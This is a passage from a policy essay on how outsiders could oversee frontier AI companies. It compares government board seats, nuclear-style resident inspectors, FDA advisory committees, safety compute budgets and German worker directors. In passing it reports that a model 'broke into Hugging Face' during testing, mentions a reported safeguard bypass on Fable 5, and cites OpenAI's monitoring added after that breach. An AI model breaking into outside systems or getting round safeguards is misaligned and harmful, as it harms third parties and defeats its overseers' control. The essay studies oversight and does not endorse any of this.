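The other fear is political control. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, and the two were in a legal fight over a contract, according to Arab News in *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Trump signed the June order ten days before the directive on Fable. When he signed it, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that it gave the National Security Agency's director so much discretion that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

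The evidence is mixed, though the timing looks bad. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government was worried about powerful cyber models in general. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own, with almost no explanation. To get the models back, Anthropic had to commit, among other things, to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That could mean sensible safety testing, or it could give the government a lasting say over what the company publishes.

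A government director would see a company's plans, its weaknesses and perhaps its political strategy, which a hostile government could use against it. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, adds that other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation, and that companies might use their government directors to win contracts or lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It also worries that government directors on rival companies' boards would share an agenda. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the commission's representatives at OpenAI and Anthropic would pursue the same five goals.

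The bill includes some protection against presidential control. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But both leaders who supply the lists of candidates come from the majority party in their chamber. If one party held Congress and the White House, the other party would have to rely on the four-seat limit and on being consulted about some of the lists.

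Despite its experience in June, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. It asks for a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would limit an administration's discretion in a way that a board seat can't, because a director doesn't have to give reasons for her vote.

### Inspectors inside the plant

People who want the state inside AI companies can accept most of these objections and still argue for a state presence without a vote. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked this way since the late 1970s. It has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They work for the agency, live nearby and have an office on site.

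Federal rules give resident inspectors the same access as the plant's regular employees and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector can walk into the control room in the middle of the night. Inspectors read the operators' logs, watch repairs and safety tests, and check whether the company has fixed the faults its workers reported.

The inspector can't run the plant, though, or personally order the operators to shut the reactor down. If she sees them breaking a condition of the plant's licence, she tells them and her superiors, and the licence may then require a repair or a shutdown. The agency can issue a binding order that takes effect at once, and it decides on penalties. Since the inspector never voted for the company's plan, she has much less reason to defend it.

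Daily contact risks capture, because people who work together for years tend to become friends and see problems the same way. The NRC therefore rotates its inspectors, traditionally after no more than seven years at one plant, and forbids them to own shares in the companies it regulates. However, each new inspector needs time to learn how the plant works.

In June 2026, an inspector with an employee's access at Anthropic could have tried the reported bypass on Fable 5 herself and told the Commerce Department how serious it was before the department acted. An inspector at OpenAI could have watched staff test the model that broke into Hugging Face. These inspectors would resemble the embedded evaluators whom both companies have promised to admit, except that the companies couldn't send them away.

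But inspectors miss things too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. Resident inspectors were at the plant while the damage developed, and the NRC had seen signs of the leak without recognising what they meant.

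The agency's staff had also drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency then let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, which the agency's chairman disputed. If the inspector general was right, the regulator put the company's finances ahead of caution even though it held no shares or board seat, so keeping regulators off the board removes only one cause of capture.

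AI companies would also be harder to inspect than power plants. A reactor's licence lists measurable limits on things like temperature and pressure, and an inspector can check the instrument readings against them. Nobody has agreed on similar limits for a frontier model. People who can judge a model could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and moving an inspector from OpenAI to Anthropic wouldn't stop her from hoping for a job at either. The five-year employment ban that Sanders proposes for his commissioners would help, though it would put off some good candidates.

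Security risk is another drawback. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about AI models and storing them in federal systems would create a target for attackers. Inspectors would reduce this risk if they read files on the company's premises and took few copies away.

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI inspectors is their legal backing. Nuclear plant operators listen to an inspector because the NRC can take away the plant's licence. No US agency licenses frontier models, and the June order disclaims any authority to start. The Commerce Department could respond to an inspector's warning with another export control, but the one it used in June banned foreign users and ended up shutting out everyone. To give AI inspectors the influence that nuclear inspectors have, Congress would have to pass a law that lets an agency halt a training run or a release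 and specifies what evidence it needs to do so.

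## Whether wider membership changes release decisions: evidence from medicine and biology

Some supporters of wider membership think affected groups deserve a seat however they use it. Others expect new members to change the questions a committee takes up, the standards it applies or the decision it reaches. No frontier AI company appears to have put a representative member on a release committee, so nobody can test that expectation directly. But committees that review risky drugs and experiments in American medicine and biology have included laypeople alongside scientists since the 1970s, and researchers have counted some of their votes.

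### Seats and votes on a drug committee

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. When a case is difficult or controversial, the FDA can consult one of its roughly 30 advisory committees. The FDA appoints the members, mostly physicians and scientists from outside the agency, and often adds temporary members who know the subject under review.

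The two FDA committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each may also have one nonvoting industry representative. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives wherever the law allows.

The law requires the consumer seat. Since 1991 the FDA has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for people with the disease under discussion and their caregivers, as Kanter and Mankowitz explain in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026). Both kinds of representative can vote on drug committees. On medical device panels they can ask questions and comment but not vote, according to Zuckerman's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2006).

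At a meeting, the company presents its data and FDA scientists present their own review. Members of the public can speak, usually for a few minutes each. The committee then discusses and votes on questions that the FDA wrote in advance. The vote is advisory, and FDA officials make the decision.

### Comparing the votes

Two studies compare the votes of representatives and experts. Zuckerman, writing for a non-profit research group, took a random sample of six drug committees and counted their votes on approval from 1998 to 2005. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers 5,719 votes at 316 meetings between 1997 and 2012. The second column below leaves out members with financial ties to drug companies.

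| Share of votes for approval | Six committees, 1998–2005 | 316 meetings, 1997–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 74% (348 of 469) | 62.6% |
| Consumer representatives | 75% (27 of 36) | 55.9% |
| Patient representatives | All, but only three people | 68.2% |

Zuckerman concluded that doctors, scientists and consumers voted identically. But her consumer figure is based on 36 votes, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, too large to reveal a gap of six or seven points like the one in the larger study.

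The institute also ran a regression to allow for other differences between members. Consumer representatives were 22% less likely than experts to vote for approval, and patient representatives were 34% more likely. These percentages seem to describe odds. If so, when 63 out of 100 experts vote yes, about 57 out of 100 consumer representatives and 69 out of 100 patient representatives would do the same, close to the raw figures in the table. The institute's summary gives no significance test for these differences. Its overseers included lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, although it says its work doesn't necessarily reflect their views.

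At face value, the two gaps almost cancel out. One representative of each kind would be expected to cast about 1.26 yes votes between them, the same as two experts. A few votes also rarely decide the result. In a sample covering 416 drugs, only five recommendations changed when the institute removed the votes of every member with a financial conflict.

Votes may not reflect everything representatives do. Until 2007, FDA committee members voted one after another, and about 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote. After the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, that share fell to 26%. All of Zuckerman's votes come from the earlier period, and members in her transcripts describe pressure to conform, so some consumer representatives may have gone along with the doctors. Others may have influenced the doctors without it showing in the statistics, because a representative who persuades six doctors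 that a side effect matters will vote with the majority.

A fair test would compare similar committees with and without a consumer representative. That is hard to do because nearly every drug committee has one. Kanter and Mankowitz counted 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, and only ten had no consumer representative.

Experts from other fields seem to differ from doctors more than consumer representatives do. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) analysed 49 meetings held between 2011 and 2016. Voting members who were neither physicians nor statisticians, such as engineers, pharmacists and bioethicists, had more than twice the physicians' odds of voting against approval, though they spoke about 213 fewer words per meeting (the average voter spoke 1,253). The panels still recommended approval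 at 43 of the 49 meetings. These members were all specialists, so this is evidence for mixing professions but little evidence about laypeople.

The same transcripts suggest that people with a seat on the committee get more attention than public speakers. Voting members questioned public speakers at only ten of the 49 meetings, and patients at only two.

### Which outsiders lean towards approval

The views that drug committees hear from the public depend heavily on who is invited or decides to come. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reviewed 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023 and found that 82% of public speakers supported approval, according to HealthDay's *Most Speakers at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings Support Drug Approval*. Support was 99% among patients and relatives with experience of the drug, but 72% of public health advocates from groups that don't represent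 a particular disease were opposed.

Some of this comes from selection. A researcher pointed out in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that patients who think the side effects weren't worth a small chance of benefit are among those missing from the hearings. Companies often pay supporters' travel costs, and 43% of the speakers disclosed a conflict of interest. At 38% of the meetings that Kanter and Mankowitz studied, a patient or consumer representative with a seat on the committee was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies.

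Adding stakeholders does not necessarily make a committee more cautious. Patients with a serious disease may reasonably accept risks that a public health advocate would not.

### What the FDA does with the advice

The FDA's decisions usually match its advisory committees' votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) followed 409 drug committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's later action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88%. An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), covered 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found disagreement in 22%.

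The FDA goes against its advisory committees more often when they oppose a drug than when they support it. By November 2022, it had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported and 20 of the 60 they had opposed. Approval after a negative vote doesn't always mean the FDA overruled the committee, because new evidence may have arrived after the vote. One year after a negative vote, the agency was still withholding approval from 58 of 66 drugs.

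Agreement between the committees and the FDA is also weak evidence that the committees influence it. Daval and colleagues point out that the committees may persuade the FDA, may predict its decision, or may have been set up by the FDA in a way that favours the answer it wants. Their study does not separate the votes of representatives from those of experts.

The FDA has more control over the agenda than any committee member because it decides whether to call a meeting. The number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, according to research that Daval and colleagues cite. After the vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for the general population, the FDA authorised that dose a few months later without asking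 the committee again.

Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, wanted committees to vote less often on approval itself. "That decision should be made by full-time civil servants," he told an industry meeting in 2023, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on medicines.

Consumer and patient representatives have had little chance to change the scope of the FDA's decisions, because the agency writes the questions, the law sets the standard, and the committees can only advise. Members sometimes make recommendations that the FDA didn't ask for, but Zuckerman found that the agency often left out the conditions that committees had attached to their approval. The best estimate is that consumer and patient representatives shift the outcome by a few votes in each direction.

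### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee started work before anyone had agreed on the rules, whereas the FDA's committees joined a system that already had them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set it up in 1974, soon after scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that altered viruses might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. The committee's first guidelines, in 1976, covered which experiments were safe and what containment they needed.

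Its first members were scientists, although the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had proposed giving a third of the seats to nonscientists, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, ordered the NIH to add public members. Several scientists protested, including Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the technology's risks. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laypeople wouldn't understand the science. One of the new nonscientists, Ray Thornton, later chaired the committee.

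During the 1980s researchers wanted to put new genes into patients, so the committee began to ask how they would choose those patients, what they would tell them, and whether a treatment might alter the genes of the patients' descendants. In 1990 it gave the first approval of a human gene therapy experiment. By then its members had come to include ethicists, theologians and patient advocates as well as scientists and physicians, according to Medical Xpress (2018).

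This is the clearest case of a committee's agenda growing, and it grew after the new members joined. But the science was also moving from bacteria to people, so a committee made up only of biologists would have received the same proposals. In 1982 a presidential commission also called for public scrutiny of gene therapy and noted that this committee had the most experience. The commission's members did not sit on the committee, but they probably did as much as anyone to expand its role.

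The FDA, which also reviewed gene therapy, offers a rough comparison. In the 1990s, experts who assessed the committee for the NIH advised against moving it into the FDA because several of its policy functions lay outside that agency's mission. Even if the FDA had included a theologian in its reviews, that person would have struggled to get answers to questions the agency had no authority to ask. The committee's broad mandate allowed it to raise ethical questions, and its mixed membership probably made it better at pursuing them, so membership alone is unlikely to have caused the change.

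For several years, researchers needed the committee's approval before the FDA would consider a gene therapy proposal, according to CancerNetwork. The committee had 14 scientists and nine public representatives when the NIH began to withdraw it from routine reviews (Brown, *Zooming Through Review*). In May 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, decided to abolish it and end the approval requirement (BioCentury, *NIH terminating the RAC*, 1996). He argued that the FDA could handle new proposals alone, which would also spare researchers a second review.

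The committee continued, but only as an adviser. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, it received 50 to 100 proposals a year and chose about 20% of them for public discussion. In 2018 the NIH and FDA proposed ending its involvement in gene therapy trials. James Wilson, the editor of a gene therapy journal, agreed that the time was right, but credited the committee with an essential role in the field's development.

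Varmus alone decided to end the committee's power to approve. His reason was duplication, not the ignorance that Berg had feared from laypeople. The committee kept its public representatives afterward, so a change of members did not cause the loss.

### Ethics boards and biosafety committees

Research ethics boards decide whether studies on people may go ahead, and can require changes first. American boards must include a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution, but one person can meet both requirements, even on a board of ten.

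Studies of these members rely mainly on what they say about themselves. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that the 28 nonscientists on the NIH's 14 boards said they contributed actively and that others listened to them. Most felt their main responsibility was to review consent documents, which explain a study to people who might join it. At university medical centres, outside and nonscientist members felt ill prepared and not respected. Members of all kinds were unsure of the outsiders' role.

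A layperson on an ethics board is well placed to notice that a consent form makes no sense, but boards already have to examine consent, so she helps apply an existing criterion. She may also weigh risks differently. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* describes a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than federal regulations would. Those people were not board members, and the study doesn't show that boards with more laypeople reject more research.

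Some "lay" members have close ties to research. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Brian Butcher (2020) describes joining a Louisiana hospital's ethics board as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist, including 25 years representing scientists on such boards. He saw his scientific background as an advantage, and it may have been one, but a board that recruits retired researchers for its public seats shouldn't expect them to see risk the way the public does. The scoping review found that recruitment is often unsystematic and that lay members can have close connections to the universities whose research they review.

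Biosafety committees, which grew out of the 1976 guidelines, reserve more places for outsiders. They oversee laboratory work with recombinant DNA, and the NIH requires them to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, most of these committees now also review other dangerous work, such as research on deadly pathogens, although NIH policy doesn't require it. There is little sign that the community members led to this expansion, and little published evidence of how much they speak or what they raise. An institution that stores dangerous germs has its own reasons to assign the review of that work to a committee that already knows about containment.

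### What carries over to an AI release

A consumer representative on a drug committee can argue about whether the evidence meets the legal standard, but can't change it. A release committee at an AI company may have no legal standard to apply. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has to consider the company's mission, and the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework are the company's own, so a new member would have much more room to argue about what counts as safe enough. The FDA figures may therefore understate what a representative could achieve at an AI company. The early Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is a closer comparison because it helped to write the rules it applied. This greater freedom to argue also leaves more room for the bargaining that Hansmann warned about.

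Drug committees also hear two accounts of the evidence, one from the company and one from the FDA's scientists. Some experts still struggle to interpret it. In 1998 Steven Abramson, a physician on the arthritis committee, said of the statistics for the drug Arava that "in my ignorance I can be very impressed with the data". Doctors later linked Arava to 130 severe liver reactions, 22 of them fatal. At an AI company, the same organisation may build the model, choose the tests and summarise the results, in which case a union nominee would hear only the company's account.

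The FDA's committees normally meet in public. When the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against a nearly unanimous committee vote, the public could see this, and the agency's reputation suffered. An AI company's committee meets in private, so overruling a dissenting member would harm the company's reputation far less, unless the company had to publish the member's reasons.

A single vote, however, is more likely to decide the result on a smaller committee. Suppose each member independently has a 63% chance of voting yes, like the experts above. On a committee of 11, the other ten members would split evenly about 17% of the time, leaving the consumer representative to decide the result. On a committee of five, the other four would split evenly about 33% of the time. Real members influence one another, so both figures are probably too high, but a seat on a small release committee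 should still matter more than one at the FDA.

AI also differs from medicine in who bears the risks. A patient who takes a new drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, so a patient representative has reason to weigh one against the other. With an AI model, customers may get most of the benefit while outsiders bear the harm, such as a hospital that attackers use the model to target. Business customers would probably lean towards release, as patients who have tried a drug lean towards approval. A general "stakeholder" seat could easily go to a customer, so a company that wants the hospital's side argued has to seat someone who speaks for hospitals.

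An AI model can change after its release, which is the hardest difference to allow for. The company may retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, sometimes within weeks. A smaller version of this problem has occurred in medicine. In 2003 the FDA cleared a contact lens solution, ReNu with MoistureLoc, without sending it to an advisory panel, because the agency accepted it as substantially equivalent to products already on sale. Bausch & Lomb withdrew it in 2006 after reports of eye infections and blindness. Zuckerman writes that FDA inspectors noted the formula had changed without any clinical trials, though the cause of the infections was not yet public.

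An AI company could likewise call a much more capable model an update and never send it to the release committee. A representative member could do nothing about that unless the committee, rather than the staff who want to ship the model, decided which changes needed a new review.

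## Whether wider membership changes how resources are shared out

By the time a release committee sees a model, the company has already decided how much computing power to use for building it and how much for making it safe. Products, new models and safety work all compete for the same chips, so a seat on the committee that allocates the chips might matter more than a vote on release. But it might matter less, because the committee is choosing an amount, and members who want very different amounts can end up with what the middle of the group already wanted.

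### Where the computing power goes

Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. About $2.4 billion of that went to serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude accounted for at least $5.9 billion, or 66% of the total. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, so any chip it uses for research could have earned money from customers. All of its work draws on one pool of chips, and its prospectus doesn't explain how the company divides them.

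Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Perhaps little of the research half goes into the final training runs for released models. In 2024, those runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development, according to Epoch AI. A committee that voted only on those runs would have left staff to decide how to spend the remaining 90% or so.

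Safety gets a small share of the computing power used for AI research, at least at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company disclosed that about 6% of that computing power went to safety work in a sample week in July (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). The figure was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so counting it as safety work would give a higher share.

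If 6% was typical of the whole half-year, safety research got roughly $360 million, or 4% of everything Anthropic spent on computing. This estimate is rough because the sample week, which ran from 13 to 20 July according to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, fell just after the half-year ended, and because the $5.9 billion includes internal uses that may not count as research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the time the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through hiring and partly because existing staff switched to that work. The growth picked up after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident. But the figure counts only weeks of human work, and a team can double in size without getting the chips it needs.

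### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem and expected many other teams to contribute.

The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. If "secured to date" meant the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, the promised fifth would have been only 1.2% of the company's capacity two years later. The share would have been larger if OpenAI was also counting chips it had ordered but not received.

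Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to 20% of even the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that leadership reassessed computing budgets every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. Leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests, and Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. It disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left.

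One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have refused almost every request for three years and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after he lost his seat, while another said it had existed from the start. The sources also described him as the only person on the team with enough political capital to win the argument over chips. He lost his seat and his influence inside the company at the same time, so the case doesn't show which of the two had helped. It does suggest that a sympathetic director has little direct say in the quarterly budget. A representative member who wanted more safety research would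 need to attend the budget meetings, or get the board to adopt a minimum share of chips for it, with a date and a method of counting.

She would also need to check that the company kept to it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose and chip hours of every computing job in a database and publish the resulting split. They concede that a company trying hard to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its embedded evaluators will monitor the split too.

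### What a few votes can move

Suppose a committee can see the figures and has real power over the budget. Its five members are all insiders, and they want to give safety 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 15% of the company's computing power. The median, or middle value, is 10%, and the mean is 9%. The company then adds outsiders who each want 40%.

| Members | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 10% | 9% |
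| Five insiders and two outsiders | 10% | 18% |
| Five insiders and four outsiders | 15% | 23% |
| Five insiders and six outsiders | 40% | 26% |

If each committee member prefers whichever proposal is closer to her own figure, the median of the members' figures beats every alternative in a straight majority vote. The economist Duncan Black published this result in 1948. With two outsiders on the committee, a proposal to raise the share from 10% to 15% fails by four votes to three, supported only by the outsiders and the insider who already wanted 15%. With four outsiders, the same proposal passes by five votes to four, but a further increase to 20% fails because only the outsiders want it.

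Outsiders therefore have very little effect on how resources are shared out until they are close to a majority, at which point they change almost everything. This is a problem for both sides of the debate, because two seats are too few for a safety group to get the budget it wants or to wreck the company's plans.

Adding two seats would change the result much more if the committee averaged its members' figures. But averaging rewards exaggeration. If both outsiders asked for 100% instead of the 40% they wanted, the mean would rise from 18% to 35%. The insiders could then ask for zero, and the mean would no longer reflect much of what anyone thought. With a majority vote, the outsiders gain nothing by asking for 100%, because the middle member's figure decides the outcome and it stays the same.

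A minority can still win by persuasion. If the two outsiders convince one of the insiders who wanted 10% to support 15%, the median moves to 15%, the same effect as giving outsiders two more seats. New information might change an insider's mind, for example if an outsider asks how many safety experiments are waiting for chips and the answer surprises the head of research.

Control of the agenda can matter even more. Suppose the two outsiders write the only proposal, the others can only accept or reject it, and safety gets nothing if they reject it. An insider who wants 10% would prefer 19% to zero, because 19 is closer to 10. So a proposal of 19% passes with five votes out of seven. If a product manager who wanted 5% wrote the proposal instead, she could propose 5% and everybody would accept it. The same members, with the same opinions, would therefore approve a safety budget nearly four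 times as large when the outsiders write the proposal.

The power of a veto likewise depends on what happens when the committee can't agree. If the safety budget stays at last quarter's 5%, an outsider who vetoes an increase to 10% only hurts her own cause, and the insiders know it. If the company can't start its next training run without an approved budget, she can hold out for well over 10%. She would therefore have more influence on the safety budget if she could veto training than if she could veto only the safety budget itself.

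Real insiders also change their minds without any new members. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI accepted the 20% computing overhead for monitoring described in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), and no outsider with a vote had to force the decision. In terms of the example, the breach changed the insiders' own figures, which would have had more effect than adding two or even four seats.

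The example also assumes that all outsiders want the same thing, but they may not, because chips for extra safety work have to be taken from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a fixed stock of computing power between customers, safety research and capability research (work that makes models more powerful). In this model, taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research delays those capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

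In Gan's baseline case, giving safety work extra chips early on, at customers' expense, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These numbers depend on his assumptions and aren't forecasts. But if he is even roughly right, a representative of business customers would have a strong reason to vote against one of the most effective ways to fund safety. Adding such a representative to widen the committee could therefore add a vote for the product side.

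### Consumer reviewers in breast cancer research

The US Army's breast cancer research programme provides some evidence on what laypeople do when they help to divide a research budget. The programme exists largely because patients and their supporters campaigned for it, after which Congress gave it $210 million for 1993. From 1995 it seated consumers, mostly breast cancer survivors nominated by advocacy groups, with full votes on the panels that judged the scientific merit of research proposals.

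Each panel member scored a proposal from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the programme averaged the scores. Averaging is the rule that should give a few outsiders the most effect, but only if their scores differ from the other members'. For instance, if a panel has 13 scientists and two consumers, and both consumers score a proposal a full point worse than the scientists do, the average rises by only 0.13. That could change whether a proposal right at the funding line is funded, but would not affect most others.

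Andejeski, Bisceglio, Dickersin and colleagues (2002) found, in *Quantitative Impact of Including Consumers in the Scientific Review of Breast Cancer Research Proposals*, that consumers and scientists on the 1995 panels mostly scored proposals alike and that the consumers' votes seldom made much difference to the outcome. A companion study from the same year, *Benefits and Drawbacks of Including Consumer Reviewers in the Scientific Merit Review of Breast Cancer Research*, used questionnaires from before and after the meetings. Scientists generally had a better opinion of the arrangement afterwards, though some still worried about the consumers' lack of scientific training.

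The scores have the same limitation as the FDA votes. A consumer who persuaded the scientists during the discussion would look the same in the data as one who already agreed with them.

The studies also covered only one stage of the process. Merit scores rank proposals against one another, but they don't determine how money is split between prevention and treatment. A second panel, which also included consumers, recommended what to fund in light of the programme's goals. Its work is closer to dividing chips between products and safety, but the comparison of merit scores can't show whether consumers changed its recommendations.

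The breast cancer advocates had their largest measurable effect before they had any seats. They helped persuade Congress to spend $210 million, whereas their votes on the 1995 panels moved some average scores by a fraction of a point. A group that wants more safety research at an AI company might get further by campaigning for a legal minimum than by asking for two places on a budget committee. It could also try both, as the advocates did.

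### Worker seats on German boards

Far more money is at stake in codetermination, the legal right of employees to elect some of a company's board members. German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers and approves major decisions. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at most companies with 500 to 2,000 workers and half of it at larger ones. Even there, the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote to break ties.

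Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, compared companies where employees held half the board seats with companies where they held a third. The stock market valued the first group 31% lower. They concluded that employees had used their power to steer companies towards their own interests, such as keeping jobs that shareholders would have cut.

In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) found almost the opposite of what that result suggests. They studied a reform of August 1994, before which even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of board seats. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while most older ones had to keep their worker directors. This let the economists compare companies founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after. They made the same comparison for limited liability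 companies, which the reform didn't affect, in case something else about the economy had changed.

Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or labour's share of income, and no clear effect on profits. If anything, companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as machinery, and outsourced less of their work. Workers who expected to stay for years may have preferred a better-equipped company to a quick pay rise, or board seats may have helped workers and employers trust each other's promises about investment.

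The studies disagree partly because Gorton and Schmid measured the effect of raising workers' share of the seats from a third to half, while Jäger, Schoefer and Heining measured the effect of raising it from none to a third. The median example would predict a larger effect from the step to half. Workers with a third of the seats lose every vote on which the shareholders' side stays united. On a board with ten members on each side, the chair's second vote still lets a united shareholders' side win, but the workers gain a majority if one shareholder representative votes with them.

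The studies also differ in how well they separate the effect of worker seats from the effects of other company traits. German law gives workers half the seats only at large companies, which tend to be in older industries and have stronger unions and more complicated businesses. Gorton and Schmid adjusted for measurable differences, but some of the 31% may still reflect other differences between companies above and below the threshold. The later study has less of this problem because a company founded in the spring of 1994 probably looked much like one founded that autumn. But it covers smaller companies, so its results are less informative about a giant like Google.

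A company can also have a low share price and stable wages at the same time. Share prices reflect what investors expect to receive, so they fall if a company keeps staff it doesn't need, even if nobody's pay rises. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found evidence that at German companies where employees held half the board seats, skilled workers were safer from layoffs when their industry had a bad year, and employees accepted wages about 3% lower in return. Unskilled workers, who rarely sit on the board, did not get the same protection.

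In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that employee directors had little if any effect on pay at Norwegian companies, after allowing for company size and unionisation. Workers at companies with employee directors do earn more than other workers, but the researchers traced this to those companies being larger and more unionised.

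In a later review of this literature, *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) conclude that codetermination has zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. They suggest this is because the laws give workers little real authority and because workers in these countries already have other ways to be heard. Workers at American AI companies may not have those other ways, since unions there are rare, but adding one or two employee directors to a board of seven would still give them little real authority.

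### Engineers, outsiders and the safety budget

The German results depend on a tie to the company that most outsiders lack. A worker director's future pay comes from the company, so she has a reason to care whether its investments succeed. She also hears from colleagues every day. At an AI company, they might tell her that a safety team had lost its computing chips, while a director from a civil society group might have to wait for the quarterly report, which might not mention it.

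But the same tie could work against safety spending. German worker directors seem to have favoured investment, and investment at an AI company could easily mean a bigger training run. Many AI employees own shares, as OpenAI's staff did when they forced Altman's return. Engineers also want computing power for their own work. In a survey published by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep advanced coding agents for three months. A director they elected might give their tools priority over the alignment team.

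A civil society group doesn't gain when the company grows, so its representative can ask for a cut in capability research without harming her members. The other directors know this, so they may discount what she says about the budget. She also has no colleagues at the company who could strike or resign in her support. The German evidence doesn't show that directors like her would lead a company to invest more, because the two most likely explanations for the increase found there depend on people who expect to keep working at the company.

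Neither kind of director has quite the same interests as the people safety research is supposed to protect, most of whom will never work for an AI company. In the German finding on layoffs, board seats did less for unskilled workers than for skilled workers at the same companies, so they may do even less for people outside the company.

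## What wider membership costs in speed and focus

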